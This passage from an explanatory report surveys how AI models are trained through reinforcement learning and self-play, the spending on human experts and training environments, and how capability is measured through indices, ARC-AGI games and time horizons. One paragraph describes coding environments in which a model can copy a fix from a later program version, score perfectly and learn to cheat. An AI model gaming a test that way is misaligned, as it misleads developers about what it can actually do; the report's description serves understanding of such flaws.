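| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did far better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made models choose more reliably among solutions they could already produce. DeepSeek gave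 a partly similar explanation of R1-Zero, saying that pretraining had exposed the base model to a great deal of written reasoning, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

At high values of k, though, a base model's score can overstate its ability, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Luck matters less in programming, where a solution has to pass many tests. The comparison may also depend on how long and varied the training is. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for longer than usual and on more kinds of problem. The trained model stayed ahead of its base model at high k and solved some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had.

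Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model separately for each of a set of hard programming problems. The model wrote simpler, related problems, practised on them and then returned to the original. For a question about greatest common divisors, it practised counting how many numbers share a divisor and then searching for the largest divisor that works. The share of correct solutions rose by 35 percentage points without any program to check answers to the original problems, but the gains disappeared when the model had almost never found the right answer before training.

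Reinforcement learning can create new skill, since AlphaGo Zero began with random play. For language models, the evidence fits a narrower conclusion, that training most dependably turns occasional success into regular success. It can also teach models to solve problems they couldn't solve before when easier problems lead up to them. Small gains in reliability at each step make a large difference over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 90% of the time.

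### Drift, narrowing and collapse

Yu and colleagues report that self-training methods such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero often stop improving early and may then get worse. One cause is drift, in which a model rewards its own mistaken beliefs and so strengthens them. Another is loss of diversity, in which the model's questions become more alike. In their run of R-Zero, a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20 during the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long. Longer questions contain more word combinations and are harder to answer, so the questions appeared more varied and demanding when the model was mostly adding words.

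A related failure, called model collapse, can occur when each new model learns to imitate the output of the previous one. Suppose 1% of a body of text concerns a rare disease. A sample of 100 passages has a 37% chance of missing the disease entirely. If it does, a model trained only on that sample learns nothing about the disease, and neither do later models trained only on its output. Over many generations, rare content disappears and errors build up. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The damage was much smaller when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original human data. Huang and colleagues cite this work as a reason to filter what a model generates before training on it.

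Filtering helps because it adds information. A program that runs code rejects wrong answers however confident the model is, so training on checked solutions differs from copying a model's output. But a check on correctness can't keep the problems varied. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model posing problems for itself cannot go beyond what it already knows, so they gave theirs documents to draw on. Their 30-billion-parameter model writes small interactive environments as computer programs, then learns to act in them. On eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning, it scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best comparison model, which had practised in a fixed set of environments. They found that documents from a large pretraining collection and a memory of environments the model had already written were both critical. *Dr. Zero* (2026) brings in outside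 information through a search engine, and reports results that match or exceed those of search agents trained on human-selected questions.

These methods still rely on material that people wrote, but not on exercises written for the purpose. Yu and colleagues tested how much a small number of such exercises would help. Their method, R-Few, gives the question-writing model up to five human examples at a time. The solver then trains on questions of medium difficulty, some written by people and some by the model. The human examples came from a collection of 232,000 questions and answers, so 1% is about 2,300 and 5% is about 11,600.

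| Training after pretraining | Human-labelled examples | Average score, 4-billion-parameter model | Average score, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With R-Few, the larger model used 5% of the human examples and scored slightly higher than General-Reasoner, another team's model that used the full collection. The smaller model was still 3.6 points behind, so how far human examples can be reduced may depend on how capable the model already is. The questions in R-Few also stayed steady in length and variety during training.

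The human examples affected what the model learned as well as how steadily it learned. When Yu and colleagues took all the examples from one subject, scores usually rose most in that subject, and mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects. A few thousand examples could therefore guide a much larger amount of self-generated practice, but someone still had to choose the examples.

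## Records of the human work and data that training still uses

Researchers can train models with fewer human examples, but companies competing to build the best product may still buy as many as they can. Their purchases and the amount of human text left to train on are evidence of what training uses in practice.

### The forecast that experience will outgrow human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of that field, made a prominent case that AI will depend less on human data. They divide AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaZero practised on closed problems with an exact score and became superhuman but narrow. In the era of human data, language models gained breadth from text but lost much of the ability to discover things for themselves. They predict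 that in the coming era of experience, agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and that this data will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems".

Silver and Sutton agree with Guo and colleagues that imitation limits a system, and add that strong models are running out of text that could improve them. They argue that a fixed method of generating synthetic data soon becomes too easy for an improving model, whereas an agent's own experience gets better as the agent does. Human judges also limit a system when they score a plan before anyone has tried it, because they can't reward an idea they fail to appreciate. A cooking assistant could instead learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, which is still human feedback but is based on the result.

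AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker, about 1,000 for every human proof.

Much other experience is slower or more dangerous to gather. In Harris (2025), *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad describes the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. An AI learning to control them by trial and error could melt the beam pipe with one mistake. Another physicist, Kyle Cranmer, expects the method to work well where experiments are quick and almost free. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials will still take time. The forecast is therefore much better supported for mathematics and software than for medicine. Investors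 are willing to back it beyond mathematics and software. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round reported at about $1 billion, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of text each, with 4 bytes per token. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's own calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each value, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

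Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on without a significant loss of performance, but training on the same text several times can have the same effect as having up to five times as much data. Adjusted for quality and repetition, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion would be about 5% of that.

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The date of exhaustion comes from solving

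10 trillion × 2.4ⁿ = 300 trillion

which gives n = 3.9 years, or 2028. This matches the median forecast of Villalobos and colleagues, whose range runs from 2026 to 2032. They also point out that the historical growth rate could not continue indefinitely even with unlimited text, so the true date may be later.

Running out of new public text would not end training. The stock excludes private text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images and video are equivalent to another 1,650 trillion tokens. Earlier research they cite found that repeating text or adding code could make up for losing up to three quarters of a text supply. But the limit gives companies a reason to look for other material, which they can generate or pay people for.

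### What companies buy from experts

AI companies pay people a great deal for training data. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article from The Verge, reports rough estimates by investors and industry insiders that they spent over $10 billion on it that year. About five companies accounted for most of the spending.

Firmer figures exist for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. According to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large models on which other products run. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary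 of the same reporting.

Much of this money pays for rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows Katya, a writer who joined a Mercor project after losing her marketing work to AI. Several hundred people on the project were inventing plausible user requests, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing the criteria that made it ideal. A task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. No automatic test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals to define one. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

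AI developers also spend heavily on training environments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, counted more than 35 companies selling them. A copy of a website cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack could cost around $300,000. But one copy can support hundreds of tasks, so the cost per task may be modest.

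The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes the same shift in demand within China, from labels to tasks, environments and the programs that check answers. Buyers there have become stricter. They train models with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helped, and blacklist suppliers of messy data.

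Most of these numbers come from leaks, insiders or sellers, and none covers the whole market, but they all show an increase. As of 2026, AI systems have not become less dependent on human training in the sense of companies paying for less human work.

### How much of the material AI makes itself

Some of what companies buy as human expertise is partly made by AI. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries. This suggests that Mercor uses AI heavily in its work, although "salaries" may leave out what it pays contractors. A researcher quoted by Barber and Denain worried about how to stop contractors from using language models to write their tasks. 虎嗅网 mentions reports that some suppliers had experts put their names to AI-generated data.

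Developers only occasionally disclose how much of their training data was made by AI. AI made more than half of the fine-tuning examples for Tülu 3, and 99.9% of the combined total of AlphaProof's self-generated and human proofs. Neither figure covers all of training. The share of examples made by AI is also a poor measure of dependence on people, since a small number of human examples can determine what the rest are like, as a few thousand did in R-Few.

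AI is less reliable at building whole environments. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the usual practice was to have AI write "a buggy website which isn't useful". Faulty scoring is harder to notice than a broken page. In one kind of coding task, a model is supposed to fix a bug but can look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. If it copies that fix, it gets a perfect score and learns to cheat. One founder said closing such loopholes takes "many many iterations".

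Carefully built tests have similar faults. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and that a check of 138 of its problems found substantial defects in 59.4%. AI can produce tasks in bulk, but people still do much of the work of deciding which are sound.

### Practice needed by models and by people

Models need far more material than people do. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours a day gets through about 220 million words in 20 years. DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion training tokens are nearly 12 trillion words, or about 54,000 times as many. In Go, someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would complete about 110,000, and AlphaGo Zero played 45 times as many in its three-day run.

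These comparisons somewhat favor people, because the model's reading covers more languages and subjects than any person could study, and a person also learns from sight, touch and conversation. But the gap remains large for a single skill. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task in a training run and that developers reuse the task in five runs. The total is 320 attempts, far more than an employer would give a new clerk at the same expense report. At 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, the attempts cost $2,400 per task, the figure that Barber and Denain cite.

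Slow learning makes a model more dependent on people only when people have to supply each example. When a program can score the model's attempts, companies make up for the slow learning with more computing power.

A person also keeps learning on the job. Silver and Sutton note that in most exchanges with a language model, little or nothing carries over to the next one. They want agents to have "streams" of experience lasting months or years, so that a language tutor could notice what a student keeps forgetting and change its methods. Some existing methods do part of this. GPT-6 Astra could carry its reasoning forward from one request to the next in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and *Test-Time Self-Play* adjusted a model's parameters for each hard problem it met, but neither accumulates skill as a person does over a career.

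Companies feed experience from real use back into training in batches. Barber and Denain say that Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks. 虎嗅网 gives prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of an office task. When the founder of one profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend said to give up the product and sell the data.

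If models come to learn continuously from use, human input will become harder to count. A lawyer who corrects an AI-written contract would be teaching the model, but the correction would not appear on any data company's invoice. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that learning from experience can include learning from people. Their example is a dog, which learns entirely from experience, including its interactions with its owner.

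### Total human input and human input per skill

Rising spending on experts is compatible with falling dependence in one important sense. Take an invented company that pays experts to write practice tasks:

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written, at 10 hours each | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Total expert hours | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Kinds of work the model does reliably | 100 | 600 |
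| Expert hours per kind of work | 1,000 | 500 |

The company uses three times as much human labour, and each new ability needs half as much. In general,

total human input = number of abilities × human input per ability

so the total rises whenever abilities multiply faster than the input per ability falls.

The argument for planning around AI's direction depends on a fall in the human input needed per ability, even if total input does not fall. If each of 6,000 kinds of work took 1,000 hours of expert time to teach, the total would be 6 million hours, and the supply of willing experts could limit how fast AI progresses. At 100 hours each, the total would be 600,000 hours. The savings would also have to continue as the remaining abilities get harder to teach, and these invented numbers are not evidence that they will.

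Actual records don't settle the matter either, because there is no agreed unit of ability to divide the human work by. They do allow a rough comparison between spending on human experts and spending on computing. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Revenue at Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, has grown at least as fast. Mercor may have taken business from rivals, so its growth could overstate the market's, but it gives no sign that companies are replacing experts with computing power dollar for dollar.

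Mechanize argues that they should not, because a poor task wastes the $2,400 of computing spent on it. As computing budgets rise, it therefore makes sense to pay more for good tasks. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound as long as expert work improves the tasks. The argument implies that total human input will keep growing for some time, even if each hour of work achieves more.

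### Does every field need its own training data?

In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), an essay on his blog Wyclif's Dust, David Hugh-Jones doubts that AI will learn much more from each hour of expert work than it does now. He argues that progress from pretraining was misleading because the internet holds text on plumbing and actuarial science in the same format, so one method taught models about both. Learning to do the two jobs takes different kinds of practice, and people acquire much of the skill by doing the work and never write it down. Being a good lawyer does not make someone a good doctor, and Hugh-Jones expects the same of AI, predicting "a slow grind where different domains of expertise are conquered one by one".

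Companies' purchases give this view some support. If practice in mathematics and code had been enough, they would have little reason to pay for spreadsheets, expense reports and legal rubrics. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), goes further in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writing that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, though his company sells that knowledge.

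Skills do transfer partly between subjects. Coding practice improved performance in mathematics in *Absolute Zero*, and mathematics examples helped in other subjects in R-Few. But these are neighbouring fields with definite answers, so the results are weak evidence that skills would transfer to law or nursing.

A better reply is that AI companies could afford to make separate tasks for each field. If there are 1,000 occupations, each needs 1,000 tasks, and each task costs $2,000, the top of the usual range, the total is $2 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even with 10,000 tasks per occupation, the total would be $20 billion, about half of what Anthropic would spend in a year at that rate. AI systems could therefore need new tasks for each field and still learn the fields quickly, if companies work on many at once.

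Money may not be the main constraint, however. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. The estimate also assumes that someone can write a scored task for every part of an occupation, which is plausible for filing accounts but much less so for calming a frightened patient or deciding which of two schools should close.

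## Test scores: whether AI systems are becoming more general

AI companies buy practice tasks for one field after another, so rising test scores can reflect either a more general ability or separate preparation for each field.

### How many tests become one index

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was clearly the better model. Recent models would nearly all get top marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. To compare models from different years, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one capability index. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

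score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Here is what the formula gives for two invented tests, both with a slope of 2:

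| | Easy test (difficulty 1.2) | Hard test (difficulty 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (capability 1.60) | 69% | 14% |
| GPT-5 (capability 2.65) | 95% | 57% |

On the hard test, for instance, GPT-5 gets σ(2 × (2.65 − 2.5)) = σ(0.3) = 57%. The same 1.05 difference in capability produces a gap of 43 points on the hard test but only 26 on the easy one, where GPT-5 is close to full marks.

In practice, researchers know the scores and have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of all the possible combinations of model and test. They used a computer to search for the values that came closest to reproducing those scores. Although most scores were missing, researchers can still compare a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard test, as long as other models took both.

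The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If this trend continues, capability will reach about 4.4 in October 2028, three such gaps above GPT-5. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. They also found that a forecast made the same way in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

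### Whether progress has sped up

Ho and colleagues found signs that progress sped up from April 2024, rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their index. This is weak evidence on its own, because their method also produced a speed-up 38% of the time on average in simulated data with perfectly steady progress.

Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used more measures and a stricter test. It fitted eight possible shapes of progress, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months of data. The four measures were Epoch AI's capability index, an index of mathematics tests, time horizons (the length of task a model can finish) and WeirdML, a programming test.

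The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the current rate of progress is uncertain. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

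Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best in these fields, and AI companies have targeted them. The progress is real, but it could make AI more uneven instead of more general. Nobody has shown a similar speed-up for teaching, negotiation or nursing, partly because no long series of test scores exists for them.

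### What a common factor can and cannot show

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Factor analysis measures how much of this pattern a single underlying quantity could explain. It finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If twelve tests were unrelated, that combination would capture only about 8% of the variation.

Scores on real tests are strongly related. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first combination captures 79% of the variation among leading models. The figure is 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten tests, and 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which covers 19 models and five tests. This is why an index that gives each model a single capability score fits so well.

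AI systems that score well on one test tend to score well on others, and this pattern has at least three possible explanations. The systems could have a general ability that drives all their scores. Companies could be applying more computation to everything, so that newer models are better at each task for separate reasons. Or companies could be training their models for every popular test. Similarly, rich countries tend to have both better roads and more doctors, even though building roads does not train doctors.

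Computation plays a part in rising capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models in which Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. But Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year with training computation held fixed. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5, so the split between computation and methods is uncertain. Neither result shows whether models gained a general ability or many separate improvements, since more computation or a better method could produce either.

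The correlation between test scores also depends on which models are included. In a group of five-year-olds and university students, scores in arithmetic, spelling and geography would be almost perfectly correlated, mostly because of age. A sample that mixes small old models with large new ones has the same problem.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* attributes 7% of the variation to a second factor, and it reports almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. Burnham, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, found a second factor in Epoch AI's data and named it "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at code and poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues likewise found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on a coding test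 and worse on a test that used images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. This suggests that companies choose, within limits, what their models are good at.

Creativity also seems to be partly separate. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor captured 82% of the variation. After a statistical correction for fluid reasoning (the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge), one factor still captured 77% of the remaining variation. So one factor may dominate in other studies partly because they used a narrow range of tests. The neuropsychological study likewise concludes from its own result that many popular tests measure the same thing.

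### Puzzles and games that models have not seen

Unfamiliar tasks better separate general ability from preparation. A model cannot have memorised the answers if researchers write the questions after its training data ended, or use a new school mathematics competition. It may still have practised on very similar questions, and competition problems are often similar from year to year. The ARC-AGI tests, which began with Chollet's 2019 puzzles, go further by using a different rule for each puzzle and keeping some of the puzzles secret.

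| Version | What the player has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | Two people: 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | Best contest entry: 24% in 2025, 91% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn a game that comes without instructions, rules or a stated goal | Best general-purpose model under standard conditions: 0.5% in March 2026, 8% in July, 63% in September, 81% in December |

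The puzzles are not hard for people. Each puzzle in the second version was given to between two and ten members of the public, and at least two of them solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The games in the third version were harder for AI than for people when ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced them in March. Two months later, OpenAI's model still scored 0.43% and Anthropic's 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under standard conditions, ahead of all other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%.

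A score of 100% on the third version means finishing every level in no more actions than a typical first-time human player. GPT-6 Astra used 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, because an AI might solve a game only after much trial and error.

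That software makes a large difference, and with it GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further with the same model in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use the program to plan. The score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%, although they replayed games that went badly and kept the better result.

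The low scores of early 2026 therefore understated what the models could learn, and part of the later rise came from changes to the software around them. This hardly matters for questions about society, since employers will use models with whatever software works best. But it does matter where the software came from, because software designed for unexplained games is another form of human input, whereas keeping a record of past reasoning is useful for almost any long job.

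A high score is also weaker evidence of generality when the system can do nothing else. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that reached 13% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Neither system can do other tasks, such as translating a letter or fixing a bug. The contest entries that now score around 90% are broader but still include a lot of work aimed at the contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. It uses an open language model whose agents write and test programs, with many adjustments to make it fit on limited hardware. No single component explained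 its success.

The results for general-purpose models are stronger evidence of generality, because the same model that learns the games also writes legal summaries and software. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish enough about their training to rule out that their models were trained on similar games. But ARC Prize keeps a set of games hidden, so a model can't have memorised those. These results make it unlikely that leading models only repeat solutions from their training data.

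### Whether practice in one field helps in another

Training a model in one field and testing it in others is a more direct way to check for general skill. The self-training experiments gave mixed results. Coding practice raised mathematics scores in *Absolute Zero*, while R-Zero improved a model's mathematics but made it worse at conversation. WeirdML's steady trend is another small sign that training for reasoning does not speed up progress in every area.

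Tools are a less obvious way for an AI system to apply skill from one field to another. In one ARC-AGI-3 experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. It used its programming skill to learn a game that was not a programming exercise. The same approach could help wherever a program can represent the problem, such as planning deliveries or allocating hospital beds, but it would help much less with comforting a patient.

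### Scores for general intelligence

Several groups have tried to define general intelligence precisely enough to measure it. The ten-area score of Hendrycks and colleagues has a clear human standard, but very different systems can get the same total. A system that earned 5 points in every area and one that earned 10 points in five areas and none in the rest would both score 50, but only the first could do something in every area. GPT-5's lack of long-term memory lowered its score by at most 10 points, though it would be a serious handicap in any job that lasts for months.

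ARC Prize instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its action counts measure part of that definition, but ARC Prize declined to describe GPT-6 Astra as AGI because the games are much simpler and less open-ended than the real world. The next version of the benchmark, which Faisal says is due in early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

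Factor analysis produces a third kind of score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* mentions researchers who named their common factor "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence testing. This score is not tied to a human reference point. It shows that one model tends to do better than another on a particular set of tests, and it would change if the tests changed.

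### Why the units may not be equal

Critics of capability scales object that none has equal units. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Nobody has shown that steps on an AI capability scale are equal in this way, so it may be meaningless to ask whether one improvement was twice as large as another.

The equal steps in a capability index come from the S-shaped curve that its designers chose. With a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of capability. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and make these steps unequal. Even with an ideal curve, the units would describe success on test questions, which may not correspond to anything people care about. For software that reads X-rays without supervision, the last few percentage points of accuracy may be worth more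 than all the earlier ones. A tool that suggests new drugs may be valuable even if only one suggestion in ten is good.

This is a problem for claims about the speed of progress. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 1, 2 and 3, so progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, and progress appears to accelerate, although the models and their ranking are the same. Time horizons and capability indices differ in a similar way. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on a chart of the index corresponds to roughly exponential growth in the time horizon.

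The critics also suggest that new tests could explain the apparent acceleration of 2024. Many tests introduced around then concentrated on mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that reasoning models are trained for. Adding such tests to an index can make the newest models' scores rise faster even if their overall progress is steady. Time horizons agree with the index, but they are measured mostly on software tasks, so they are not fully independent confirmation. The critics' explanation is plausible but unproven, and reasoning models may also have brought a real acceleration.

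Even if a scale's units are unequal, it can still rank models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 on another index, where the median for comparable models is 40. Fable 5.2 is therefore stronger than the median model on those tests, but it would not be meaningful to call it 1.6 times as capable. Later leading models also beat earlier ones in many fields at once, whatever the size of the gaps. Generality, in the sense of the range of tasks a system can do, can be measured without a unit of capability. Researchers can count the kinds of task that a model completes to a fixed standard, such as a typical person's performance, and see whether the count rises. By that measure AI has become more general, most clearly in tasks whose results can be checked.

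Claims that progress has doubled in speed, or that the models of 2028 will be "three jumps" better than GPT-5, are much less secure. A forecast on the index can still be useful if it leads to a prediction that people can check. For example, a capability of 4.4 implies a score of 86% on a test with a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 2. Extrapolating on a different scale would predict a different score, and comparing both predictions with the 2028 results would show which scale had worked better.

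## Task length: how much longer the tasks AI can finish have become

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, grades AI models by the length of task they can finish, because most people know what an hour of work is, while the units of a capability index mean nothing outside the index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A 2-hour time horizon therefore describes how hard the work is, not how long the model spends on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

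### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR gets from a collection of tasks to a time horizon in five steps:

1. Researchers assemble tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts.
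3. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, so the slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.
4. The AI model attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions as the people.
5. A computer fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

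The shortest tasks take people seconds. One of the longest in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is to speed up a Python program by moving its work onto a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about 8 hours.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind Ho and colleagues' capability index, with human time in place of an abstract difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's version as

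log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the number of minutes the task takes a human. A stronger model has a higher α, and β sets how much the chance of success falls each time task length doubles. At p = 50% the left side is log(1), which is 0, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α ÷ β).

A hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a time horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes, or just over two hours. It has an 86% chance of finishing a 15-minute task and a 24% chance of finishing an 8-hour task. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of 26 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of 38 seconds or less. An employer who needs near-certain results could therefore use it only for tasks much shorter than its two-hour horizon. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones. It does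 report 80% horizons, which have grown at a very similar rate to the 50% ones.

The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks used at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore correct only some of its failures.

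### Growth from 2019 to 2026

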